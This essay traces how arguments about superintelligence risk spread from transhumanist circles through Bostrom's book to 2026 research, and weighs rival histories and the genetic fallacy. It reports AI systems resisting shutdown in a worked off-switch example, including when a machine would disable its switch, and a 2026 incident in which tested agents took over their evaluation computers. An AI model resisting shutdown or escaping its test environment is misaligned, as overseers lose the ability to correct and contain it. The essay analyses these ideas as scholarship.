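Summaries of Bostrom's book kept his hedges to varying degrees. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, diagrammed the argument for philosophers and kept the phrase "plausible default outcome". Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, wrote that our end "may" come from a machine that wants more paperclips. A blog post, *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), included Bostrom's warning that much of the book is probably wrong.

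Headline writers were less careful. *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, links to an excerpt that the magazine *Slate* had headed "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines". The excerpt was about how intelligence relates to goals, and Bostrom claimed only that bad combinations of the two are possible. Miles reported Bostrom's view that AI might instead solve problems such as disease and hunger, but the headline, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, gives only the bad outcome.

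Well-informed readers dropped the hedges too. Brundage praised the book as "highly tentative and caveated" and complained that the media misrepresented it, but in the same review he wrote that, according to Bostrom, the default outcome of superintelligence "is likely to be catastrophic". In 2010, Goertzel had named Bostrom among the knowledgeable people who did not accept the Scary Idea. But his long review of the book, *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), attributed to Bostrom the view that superintelligence is "very likely" to lead to outcomes such as human extermination unless it meets very particular conditions, which is almost exactly the Scary Idea. Goertzel also complained that people present arguments that disaster is possible as if they showed it to be likely, though his own summary of Bostrom had done something similar.

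By 2024, some accounts kept little of the caution. Quillette (2024) listed "The default outcome is (very likely) doom" as one step of Bostrom's reasoning. Its writer also explained "orthogonal to" human goals as "at variance with" them. On Bostrom's thesis, a superintelligence's goals could conflict with ours or match them, so this explanation turns a claim about what is possible into a claim that machines will oppose us.

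The institute's leaders went in the opposite direction from Bostrom. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They limited the claim to builders who use something like present methods and understanding, but they did not soften the outcome with "plausible" or "may". Goertzel's 2010 summary fits that book much better than it fits the paper the institute published that year.

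## Did academic backing win the ideas their audience?

Headlines that dropped Bostrom's qualifiers still included his job title, and one about *Superintelligence* ended with "Oxford Professor Says". If Oxford gave the ideas their wider audience, people outside the old circles should have ignored them until the book came out, then taken them up soon afterwards because of it. The dates support only part of this.

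### The audience before 2014

In the 1990s Bostrom wrote about superintelligence mainly for other transhumanists, according to Khatchadourian. After 2000 the audience grew to include LessWrong readers and people who attended the Singularity Summits. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, credits the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel with starting the Summits in 2006 under the Singularity Institute. Money came from a handful of rich sympathisers. *Timeline of AI safety* names Thiel, who co-founded PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, as the key early funders.

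AI researchers mostly kept away from these ideas. In 2007 their main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, elected Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as its president. Horvitz had been friendly with I. J. Good and noticed that people outside the field were treating Good's 1965 paper as a kind of Bible while his own colleagues ignored it. He brought a panel of researchers to Asilomar in California to consider the long-term future of AI.

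Most of the panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. They thought researchers should focus on more immediate problems, and some feared that the meeting might cause unfounded alarm. Bart Selman, who helped to organise it, remembered the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". But David McAllester, who led the discussion of long-term questions, told Khatchadourian that he could not claim to be 99 per cent certain that people were safe for fifty years.

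Bostrom thought academics neglected the subject because cranks, science fiction writers and retired physicists had occupied it, and nobody wanted to be mistaken for one of them. On this view, the ideas needed a respectable author more than new arguments. This explanation flatters Bostrom, who was that author, but it is consistent with the Asilomar panel's worry about causing alarm.

### What happened in 2014 and 2015

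Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. The table lists it with the surrounding events, using dates from Pueyo and *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Martin Rees, Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn found a centre at Cambridge to study existential risk |
| January 2014 | Google buys the AI company DeepMind and agrees to set up an ethics board |
| April 2014 | Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warn about superintelligence in a newspaper article |
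| By May 2014 | Tegmark and others found the Future of Life Institute |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* |
| August 2014 | Elon Musk recommends the book on Twitter |
| December 2014 | Hawking tells the BBC that advanced AI could end the human race |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference, open letter, Musk's $10 million for research |
| February 2015 | Sam Altman calls superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence |
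| December 2015 | Altman, Musk and others announce OpenAI |

Four of these events came before *Superintelligence*. In the April article, the world's most famous physicist and a leading computer scientist had already written that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". Cambridge and the group around Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already set up institutes. The public debate therefore began a few months before the book.

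The book quickly reached new people and became a *New York Times* best-seller, which is unusual for a work with so many endnotes. The philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered it important. Musk wrote that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes", and Altman, then head of the investment firm Y Combinator, called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic. Their praise is good evidence that they read it, but it doesn't show that the book changed their minds. Musk had already told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on a technology he thought dangerous. Bill Gates, who also recommended the book, explained his concern in January 2015 by saying he agreed with Musk "and some others".

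The open letter came out of a closed meeting in Puerto Rico that the Future of Life Institute held from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tegmark brought together AI researchers, lawyers and people from the AI safety circle, groups that seldom met. The signatories, who included many prominent researchers, agreed that work on making AI "robust and beneficial" was important and timely. An accompanying document stated that few researchers would argue with great confidence that machines had a negligible chance of surpassing people in most mental tasks. A researcher could accept both documents and still reject Bostrom's view that catastrophe is a plausible default. Nate Soares of MIRI later called the conference the turning point at which top academics began to focus on AI risk.

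The contrast with Asilomar, six years earlier, is striking, but the two meetings differed in several ways. Horvitz's panel represented a profession, while Tegmark invited people who were willing to come and discuss the subject. Bostrom's book had come out in the meantime, and deep learning, a method of training large neural networks, had suddenly begun to work far better once researchers had enough data and fast processors. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that it would take at least twenty more years of research before machines could describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a system that could caption one as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Russell told Khatchadourian that nearly all the colleagues he spoke to had seen progress they had not expected. The researchers at Puerto Rico therefore had two reasons to reconsider, Bostrom's book and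 the progress in deep learning, and we can't tell from the letter which had more effect.

Many of their colleagues were unmoved. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex", and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought people were expressing religious feelings in technical language. In 2016 Etzioni wrote an article against Bostrom's book and surveyed AI researchers to rebut the survey Bostrom had used. Russell and Allan Dafoe replied that the book's argument rested on its explanation of the danger, not on any forecast that AI was near. Etzioni had once looked into such questions and decided they were too remote to be worth pursuing. His decision to write an article and run a survey in 2016 may be the clearest sign that the book had made the subject harder to ignore.

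### Looking for better evidence than endorsements

A place on a best-seller list shows only that many people bought the book. Citation counts are no better a measure, because they give equal weight to Etzioni's attack and Brundage's praise. Brundage thought the book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books that had covered the subject before, but this is one reviewer's judgement, though an informed one. *Timeline of AI safety* credits the book with "tremendous impact" on the status of the subject, but supports this with a phrase from Russell and Dafoe's reply to Etzioni, so it is repeating the opinion of two supporters.

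The surveys don't show whether academic backing won the ideas their audience, because none asked researchers what had led them to their views. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked researchers when they expected human-level AI, as did a larger survey in 2017. Etzioni asked when they expected superintelligence.

Money leaves a better trail. *Timeline of AI safety* lists most of the grants for AI safety by Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field. From August 2015 to the end of 2017 they add up to about $48 million:

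- $30 million to OpenAI;
- $8 million to computer scientists at two universities, $5.6 million of it to Russell's new centre at Berkeley and $2.4 million to Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal;
- $4.25 million to MIRI;
- $2 million to Bostrom's institute at Oxford;
- just under $4 million to everyone else.

Bostrom's institute thus received about 4 per cent of the total, although a much larger grant followed in 2018. It also received $1.5 million of Musk's $10 million. If funders had valued Oxford's name above all, they would probably have given the institute more of this early money. But donors choose people who can do the work, and those may not be the people who convinced them it was needed. Open Philanthropy's staff had also learned the arguments in both rival circles. Daniel Dewey, who ran its AI programme, had worked at Bostrom's institute, and Luke Muehlhauser had run the Singularity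 Institute.

### People who needed no professor

Some of the most influential supporters met the ideas outside academic philosophy. Tallinn has said that he came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and contacted him. Shane Legg had won a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars from the Singularity Institute before co-founding DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at that year's Singularity Summit, and Thiel and Tallinn became early investors in DeepMind.

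When Google bought DeepMind, the founders insisted that nobody use their work for espionage or defence and that an ethics board oversee it as they came closer to their goal. This was the first time worries from the Singularity Institute's circle had shaped a large business deal, six months before Bostrom's book came out. But Legg, one of the founders, drew on academic work as well as the institute's ideas. He had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence under Marcus Hutter, whose model of an ideal agent Armstrong later used to defend the orthogonality thesis.

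Even these supporters valued academic standing. Tallinn did not need a professor to persuade him, but he helped found the centre at Cambridge with a former president of the Royal Society and a philosopher. He presumably thought other people would listen more readily to them than to Yudkowsky or himself.

Computer scientists brought a different kind of authority, based on technical expertise. In 2009 Russell and Peter Norvig cited Yudkowsky and mentioned Friendly AI in the third edition of their textbook, the standard one in the field. Students of AI could find the idea in their course reading five years before *Superintelligence*. Russell later became one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters, but he also had his own argument for preparing early, based on an example from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered how much energy atoms hold, called the hope of using it "moonshine".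 Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell told this story to researchers who assumed they would have plenty of warning.

Geoffrey Hinton is the best single case for studying what changes an expert's mind, because he spoke about the same questions before and after he changed his. He did much of the early work on deep learning and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. At the Royal Society in 2015, Khatchadourian heard him tell Bostrom that AI would arrive "No sooner than 2070". Hinton was already pessimistic about control, saying that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. The exception he mentioned was a baby controlling its mother.

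He used the same example in December 2024, according to 444's *Nőtt az esélye annak, hogy 30 éven belül kihal az emberiség* (2024), a Hungarian report of a BBC interview. This time he expected machines cleverer than people probably within twenty years. He put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, up from 10 per cent, because the technology had advanced much faster than he had expected.

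So Hinton already accepted the argument about control in 2015, and he had discussed the subject with Bostrom in person. He later changed his estimate of when it would matter because of progress in the machines themselves. Bengio, who in 2015 suspected that AI might run into a wall of complexity, has said that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made him reconsider. Neither account is a controlled test, and their fellow pioneer Yann LeCun saw the same progress and still dismissed the threat. But if academic philosophy had been enough to persuade leading researchers, Hinton should have been worried much earlier.

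### How the ideas travel now

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a commercial publisher. It sold well, although Yudkowsky has no degree and neither author held a university post. Such a book would probably have had a much smaller audience in 2014. By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares could point to chatbots that their readers used every day and to warnings from Nobel laureates. The book's success therefore shows that authors no longer needed academic backing by then, but not that they had never needed it.

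A year later, on 28 September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and twenty co-authors published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, who had heard his colleagues dismiss the idea at Asilomar seventeen years earlier. Those three signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report. Horvitz knew Good before Bostrom had written anything, so at least one co-author can trace the idea directly to its source rather than through Oxford.

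The paper's evidence comes largely from companies. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal AI research with only high-level supervision, up from about 1 per cent five months before. The paper's other main step is to measure the returns to research effort, which Good had to guess. According to 董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese report on the paper, it uses *r* for these returns. *r* is usually defined as the number of times AI software doubles in effectiveness each time the total research effort put into it doubles.

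Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that better software also means a more productive workforce. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the total effort makes the workforce 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as productive. The next doubling needs twice as much work, so it takes 2 ÷ 2.3, or about 87 per cent, as long as the last one, and progress speeds up. If *r* is 1.9, the next doubling takes about 54 per cent as long. If *r* is 0.8, it takes about 15 per cent longer, and progress slows.

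The paper cites studies of three areas of AI research whose central estimates for *r*, the returns to research, run from about 1.2 to 1.9. It estimates that if research became fully automatic and these returns lasted, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But the studies measured people doing research with more and more computing power, so *r* may be lower when only the number of AI researchers grows. The paper calls an explosion in progress uncertain and accepts that scarce hardware, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could prevent it. It asks governments to put auditors inside AI companies, require the companies to report how much of their research is automated, and prepare emergency plans.

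Journalists introduced this paper, as they had Bostrom's book, by pointing to who was behind it, but the credentials had changed. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, wrote of "AI pioneers" where the 2014 headline had mentioned an Oxford professor. On 3 October Hinton added that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon, which is consistent with his own history. Clark (2026) described a similar experience in *Automating AI Research*. After looking at the public evidence, he had "reluctantly" come to think it more than 60 per cent likely that an AI system would be able to build its own successor, without human involvement, by the end of 2028.

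Oxford still had an indirect part in the paper. The authors thank many staff at GovAI, the governance team that left Bostrom's institute in 2021, and GovAI also published a summary of the paper. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* presents the case through company data, benchmark trends and the prospect of adding millions of AI researchers to the few thousand people now working on the most advanced systems. Bostrom's institute helped to train people who now write about AI policy, even where they no longer rely on his arguments to persuade readers.

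Other writers on the subject also pass over Bostrom. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a policy centre at Georgetown University, introduces the feedback loop with Good's 1965 sentence about the explosion and names Tom Davidson, who models the economics of AI progress, as a more recent thinker. In a 2026 series of public lectures named after Hinton, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. His case rests on recent incidents, mainly the July 2026 attack in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He argued that the agents acted almost as they would have in an attempted takeover, but were not aiming at one.

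Christiano also belonged to the older circle. In 2014 he helped launch the research project AI Impacts with money that came through MIRI. Yet his host introduced him as a co-inventor of the method that made ChatGPT possible and a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency. For this audience, those are now better credentials than a chair in philosophy.

### Suppose there had been no Oxford book

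Four causes could have brought the ideas their audience, and each would have left different traces.

| Main cause | What we should expect to see | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's book and Oxford's name | little outside interest before July 2014, then converts who credit the book | partly: Altman praised it warmly, but Hawking, Tegmark and the Cambridge founders had already acted |
| The Singularity Institute's network | early supporters who knew its members, and little reach beyond them | well for Tallinn, Thiel and Legg, badly for Hinton and Bengio |
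| Scientists with standing of their own | attention whenever famous scientists speak, whatever philosophers do | well for April 2014 and September 2026 |
| More capable AI | converts soon after striking advances, even among people who knew the arguments already | well for Hinton, Bengio and Clark, less well for the worries of 2014 |

Comparable books help separate the effect of Oxford's name from that of the contents of *Superintelligence*. The judge and law professor Richard Posner discussed the dangers of general AI at some length in *Catastrophe* (2004), apparently without having learned of them from Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's chapter on the subject appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. Oxford University Press published both books, but neither set off a debate among AI researchers, so a distinguished author or a university press was not enough to start one. The comparison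 is imperfect, though, because both books covered many kinds of disaster. In October 2013 the writer James Barrat published *Our Final Invention*, a trade book entirely about the danger from AI. It drew much less notice than *Superintelligence* nine months later. The difference may be due to Bostrom's position at Oxford, the quality of his book, or Musk's recommendation.

The Cambridge centre, the Future of Life Institute and DeepMind's ethics board would have existed without *Superintelligence*, because they came first. Hawking and Russell would have kept speaking about AI risk, and the alarm that followed ChatGPT would very probably have come too. The Puerto Rico conference might well have taken place, since the Future of Life Institute was already running, but the researchers there would have had no single careful statement of the case to debate. The book's absence would have mattered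 most between 2014 and 2022, when funders, students and founders were deciding whether to take the argument seriously and AI systems were not yet frightening enough to persuade them.

The founding of OpenAI makes this counterfactual harder to settle. Altman praised Bostrom's book in February 2015, and in December he and Musk, its best-known admirer, announced the company. They had other motives, including rivalry with Google, and Musk was already worried about AI before the book appeared. But if the book made either of them more willing to start an AI lab, it also helped bring about ChatGPT, which changed Bengio's mind.

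## How do rival histories explain the ideas, and does origin bear on truth?

Hinton and Bengio could judge the progress of AI for themselves, but most people can't, so they often go by who is making an argument and where it came from. Several writers have told the history of the AI risk arguments, and some think this history should affect whether we believe the arguments.

### Gradual growth, rigour and a new discipline

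Muehlhauser, in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, argued that the ideas "grew and mutated" as they passed from mind to mind over many decades. His evidence is a timeline with thirteen entries, from Butler in 1863 to Vinge in 1993, and readers can check most of them against the old texts. But dates alone can't show that one writer got an idea from another. His 1966 entry, for example, includes D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, in which a US-Soviet arms race produces a computer that takes control of the planet. It also includes a writer named Cade, who argued that major nations would have to surrender power to "mechanical ministers" or be dominated by nations that already had. One of them may have read the other, or both may have been thinking about the Cold War.

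A commenter called the timeline cherry-picked because it left out the sceptics, who in the commenter's view included the vast majority of qualified people. Muehlhauser asked for examples from before 1993, and the commenter asked in return who had criticised God before theists started promoting him. The commenter has a fair point about the evidence, because someone who imagined a rebellious machine in 1960 and dismissed it as nonsense had little reason to write that down. A timeline of people who proposed an idea can't show how many others considered and rejected it.

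Khatchadourian gave Bostrom a larger role. He wrote that Bostrom did not intend *Superintelligence* as a deeply original work, and that his contribution was to impose "the rigors of analytic philosophy on a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought. He based this on interviews with Bostrom and people who knew him. His account fits the treacherous turn quite well, since most of its parts were old and Bostrom put them in order. It fits the orthogonality thesis less well, because Bostrom had argued for the idea behind it on the Extropians' list, so the earlier ideas were partly his own. Some of them also came from Good, Wiener and Turing, who were not marginal figures.

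In Burden and colleagues' account, thinking about the dangers of AI was extremely speculative until about 2000 and later developed into an academic discipline. Yudkowsky and Bostrom began to treat machines as rational agents that maximise expected value, and after 2014 the success of deep learning led to more experiments. Burden and colleagues quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who in *Our Final Century* placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". They consider his scepticism reasonable because the early ideas had neither a formal framework nor observations to support them. Rees later helped found the Cambridge centre that studies such risks.

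The off switch shows what they mean by progress. Good's treatment of it in 1970 was a story about a machine that chooses its own operators. Nate Soares and several colleagues later analysed a machine with a shutdown button, and asked how much value its designers should give to being shut down:

- If the value is too low, the machine will resist.
- If it is too high, the machine will try to make people press the button.
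- If designers set it so that the machine is indifferent, the machine has reason to take wild risks.

The third result is the least obvious. Suppose a machine can make 100 paperclips by working normally, and its designers credit it with 100 if they shut it down. It could instead try a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 paperclips and a 90 per cent chance of none. Without the button, the gamble is worth only 50. With it, the machine can get itself shut down whenever the gamble fails, so the gamble is worth

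0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 100 = 140.

Good's story gives a reason to worry about the off switch, but this analysis also tells designers which simple remedies will fail.

This history is weakest at the start of its second era. For the years before 2000, Burden and colleagues name Good, Lukasiewicz, von Neumann, Vinge and Kurzweil but not the Extropians' mailing list. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore appear in the 2000s as if they had no shared past, although they had already spent months arguing about what a superintelligence would want. The change from speculation to formal reasoning also looks sharper than it was, since Bostrom had described RatioBot, with its list of values and its planner, in March 1999.

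### A bundle with roots in eugenics

In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, known for her work on the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres published a much more hostile history. They invented the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they consider a single bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and cosmism is close to Extropianism. "Rationalism" here means the community around Yudkowsky and LessWrong. Longtermists think that the effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously.

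According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from the research institute Gebru founded, the values behind the movement to build general AI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes remain widespread in the movement. In their view, its members use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power.

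Part of their evidence is a line of descent. The biologist Julian Huxley wrote about transhumanism in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, as Globaia notes in a summary of their paper. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and describes the next three movements as variations on it. Bostrom's 1996 email gave critics a more recent example of the attitudes they had in mind. Torres, a former longtermist, also knows the movement from the inside.

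This mainly explains why people want to build general AI, and explains less well why they fear it. In the same Truthdig article, Torres writes that some of the utopians began to worry, as the goal came closer, that the plan might backfire. This roughly fits Yudkowsky, who went from urging people to hurry to warning them to stop. But he did so because his view of goals changed, at a time when few people thought general AI was close. Turing, Wiener and Good had all worried about control decades before the Extropian movement existed, and Omohundro reached his conclusions through the economics of rational choice.

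Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defends the movements but accepts part of the criticism. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, but both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange and that our descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compares this to American party politics, where a medieval peasant would mainly notice that both sides believe in voting. The TESCREAL label helps outsiders see such shared assumptions.

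Brennan argues that Torres wrongly treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because people who expect AI to threaten extinction within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That goes too far, because if the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, it matters a great deal whether one counts only the people now alive or also the trillions who might live later.

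### A community that judges its own work

In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe a single "epistemic community" in AI safety, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of its practices: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence* and debates AI online, then takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends her evenings reading safety research on the same forums. Each step prepares her for the next, and people who share her starting assumptions run most of them.

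Funding also came from inside the community. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded many of its projects through his Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related but gentler point, that by building their own intellectual world, these researchers escaped academia's "baggage" and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

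Ahmed and colleagues trace the community from the early 2000s, after Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued over the orthogonality thesis and long after Good's papers. Their account therefore explains how the three arguments survived and spread better than it explains their origin. Much of what they describe is also common in other fields. Economists have their own journals, prizes and career advice, and students who enter economics tend to accept its assumptions. A lack of outside checks would distinguish AI safety, but that is a matter of degree.

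In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences into AI safety, AI ethics (which concentrates on present harms such as bias) or a mixture, and examined who wrote papers with whom. About 83 per cent of collaborations joined two authors from the same category, and 5 per cent of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the links between safety and ethics. Ethics researchers also worked mostly with each other, so the isolation was not limited to people worried about extinction.

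Roytburg and Miller also give a short history, in which AI safety "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". So as late as December 2025, specialists still described the origin as philosophical and counted Yudkowsky, who has no degree, as a philosopher. Their history is background to a study of co-authorship and does not trace who wrote what first. But calling both men philosophers obscures the question of whether academics or outsiders originated the arguments.

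Other researchers trace the field to engineering. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh treat AI safety as an extension of the work that made aircraft, medicines and computer networks safer. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, added papers by following references, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails when its data contain mistakes. But their search terms, words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", bring in a great deal of work unrelated to machines seizing power. They also left out LessWrong and similar forums, which they acknowledged as a limitation.

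Their history and Roytburg and Miller's can both be right, because they describe different bodies of work that now share a name. Engineers who make classifiers robust draw little on Bostrom, and the three arguments about superintelligence draw little on aircraft safety. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* starts instead with the mathematician Wiener, who belonged to neither group and warned in 1960 about the dominance of the machine.

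### The genetic fallacy

Ahmed and colleagues write that understanding the community's culture is "crucial to evaluating" its claims. Lanier, a computer scientist who attributed fear of AI to religious feeling, went further and told Khatchadourian that it was a mistake even to treat the disagreement as a debate. By contrast, one reader told Muehlhauser that learning who first had these ideas did little to help people decide what to do now.

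The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by how people came to believe it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. A dream is not good evidence about benzene, but Kekulé's dream doesn't count against the ring, which chemists accept because of how benzene behaves.

The same applies to an argument that readers can check. Under the conditions described earlier, a paperclip machine should disable its off switch if the chance of being switched off is above 1 in 9. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and whether it is correct doesn't depend on whether a eugenicist or an Oxford professor worked it out. Lanier may be right that some people find comfort in stories about the end of the world. They could still be right about AI, either by luck or because the argument that comforts them is also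 a good one.

Knowing an idea's history can still help people decide what to check. Eugenicists often ranked people by intelligence as if it were a single quantity. Someone who learns this from Gebru and Torres might ask whether the AI risk arguments make the same assumption. Good's argument about the intelligence explosion seems to, but Chalmers rebuilt it so that it depends only on some ability that improves itself. The orthogonality thesis requires skill at planning and does not involve ranking people. The history is a good reason to raise the question, but answering it requires examining the arguments themselves.

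Gebru and Torres also make an objection that does not depend on where the ideas behind AGI came from. In the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods, but cannot properly test an undefined system such as "AGI" for safety.

### When we take someone's word

Most readers can follow the reasoning about the off switch, but they can't easily judge how hard it is to give a neural network a particular goal, or how soon a machine might outwit its overseers. They rely on testimony for claims like these, so the source's incentives and expertise matter, as does how people came to be in a position to speak.

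Suppose you think a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and an expert tells you that it is. If experts like this one endorse 90 per cent of true claims of this kind and 10 per cent of false ones, you should raise your estimate to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69 per cent.

If the expert would gain from your believing the claim, and such experts also endorse 60 per cent of the false claims, the probability that it is true falls to 27 per cent. If the expert would say the same thing whatever the facts, the probability stays at its starting value of 20 per cent. People who expose a source's motives often forget that even a completely unreliable source doesn't make a claim less likely.

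An Oxford affiliation makes an argument slightly more likely to be right. The referees who read Bostrom's 2012 article could judge whether its reasoning was clear and whether he had dealt with obvious objections, but they couldn't confirm how machines that nobody had built would behave. Universities also employ people on both sides of most philosophical questions, so an Oxford philosopher is only slightly more likely to defend a view if it is true. Bostrom's post does show that he had colleagues able to spot a bad argument and a reputation to lose by publishing one.

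A transhumanist past is weak evidence in the other direction, and it bears on some premises more than others. Daniel Hill, who knew Bostrom when both were graduate students, told Khatchadourian that Bostrom's interest in science grew out of an "understandable desire to live forever". That desire could make someone too ready to believe that superintelligence is possible and will come soon. But it would also tempt him to believe that superintelligence will be kind, the opposite of what Bostrom argued. When Bostrom first suggested that a superintelligence might be wicked, he was addressing a group that mostly wanted one built. We usually find people more credible when they admit something they would rather were false.

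People deserve less of this credit once they earn their living by giving the warning. Bostrom's institute and the Singularity Institute both raised money partly by describing the danger, so their later statements deserve more caution than a student's emails from 1998. The same applies to the sceptics. Khatchadourian observed that people who say AI is not a problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence", and he quoted a leading researcher who worried about it no more than about overpopulation on Mars. AI researchers know the most about the machines, but their careers could suffer if the public became frightened, so outsiders who rely on their word have to consider both their expertise and their interests.

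Selection can distort what a group believes even if every member is honest. Suppose 1,000 people hear an argument, 50 find it convincing and those 50 join a community devoted to it. A survey of the community would find that everybody agrees, although the argument persuaded only 5 per cent of those who heard it. A survey of AI researchers could mislead in the opposite direction, since people who think AI will be a disaster are less likely to become AI researchers.

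### Does agreement confirm anything?

Agreement between sources is useful only if they could have disagreed. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Suppose you give a claim a 10 per cent chance, and three witnesses endorse it, each of whom is three times as likely to do so if it is true as if it is false. Their endorsements raise the probability to 75 per cent if they reached their views separately, but only to 25 per cent if the second and third are repeating the first.

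People who read the same mailing list fall between these cases. They shared information but did not always accept each other's conclusions. Yudkowsky rejected Bostrom's view for years before accepting it, which is stronger evidence for the view than immediate agreement would have been. Hanson read many of the same posts and still doubts that a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. His dissent shows that reading the list did not always lead people to accept the conclusion, but it is also evidence against that conclusion.

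Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, studied a neighbouring subject, whether machines could deserve moral consideration, and found that researchers often seemed unaware of one another. Petersen, who later criticised Bostrom's account of goals, called the ethics of robot servants "strangely neglected" in 2007, although he had missed several bodies of work on it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had written about the "civil rights of robots" in 1964, but the few later writers who cited him on the point mostly mentioned it in passing.

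This was partly repeated independent discovery, but writers who have never read each other may have read the same novels. Of the 270 publications whose text Harris searched, 101 mention science fiction and 71 mention Isaac Asimov. Fiction could also connect the early writers on AI risk, and citations would rarely reveal it.

Seven of the thirteen entries in Muehlhauser's timeline belong to one chain of readers and colleagues, which runs from Butler through Turing and Good to Vinge, so the entries are less separate than their dates suggest. Good alone accounts for the entries for 1959, 1970 and 1982. Lukasiewicz's 1974 passage opens almost exactly as Good's 1965 paper does, with the claim that human survival may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine.

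A rough count for the individual ideas gives smaller numbers still.

| Idea | Main texts | Known connections | Separate discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches and locked rooms won't hold a cleverer machine | Good, 1970; Ryan, 1977; Vinge, 1993 | Vinge knew Good's 1965 paper but probably not the 1970 one | two or three |
| Intelligence does not fix goals | Hume, 1739–40; Bostrom, 1998 | Bostrom's reasons were largely Hume's | one for humans, then applied to machines |
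| Different goals lead to the same means | Yudkowsky, 2001, in part; Omohundro, 2007 | Omohundro had ties to the Singularity Institute | one, perhaps two |
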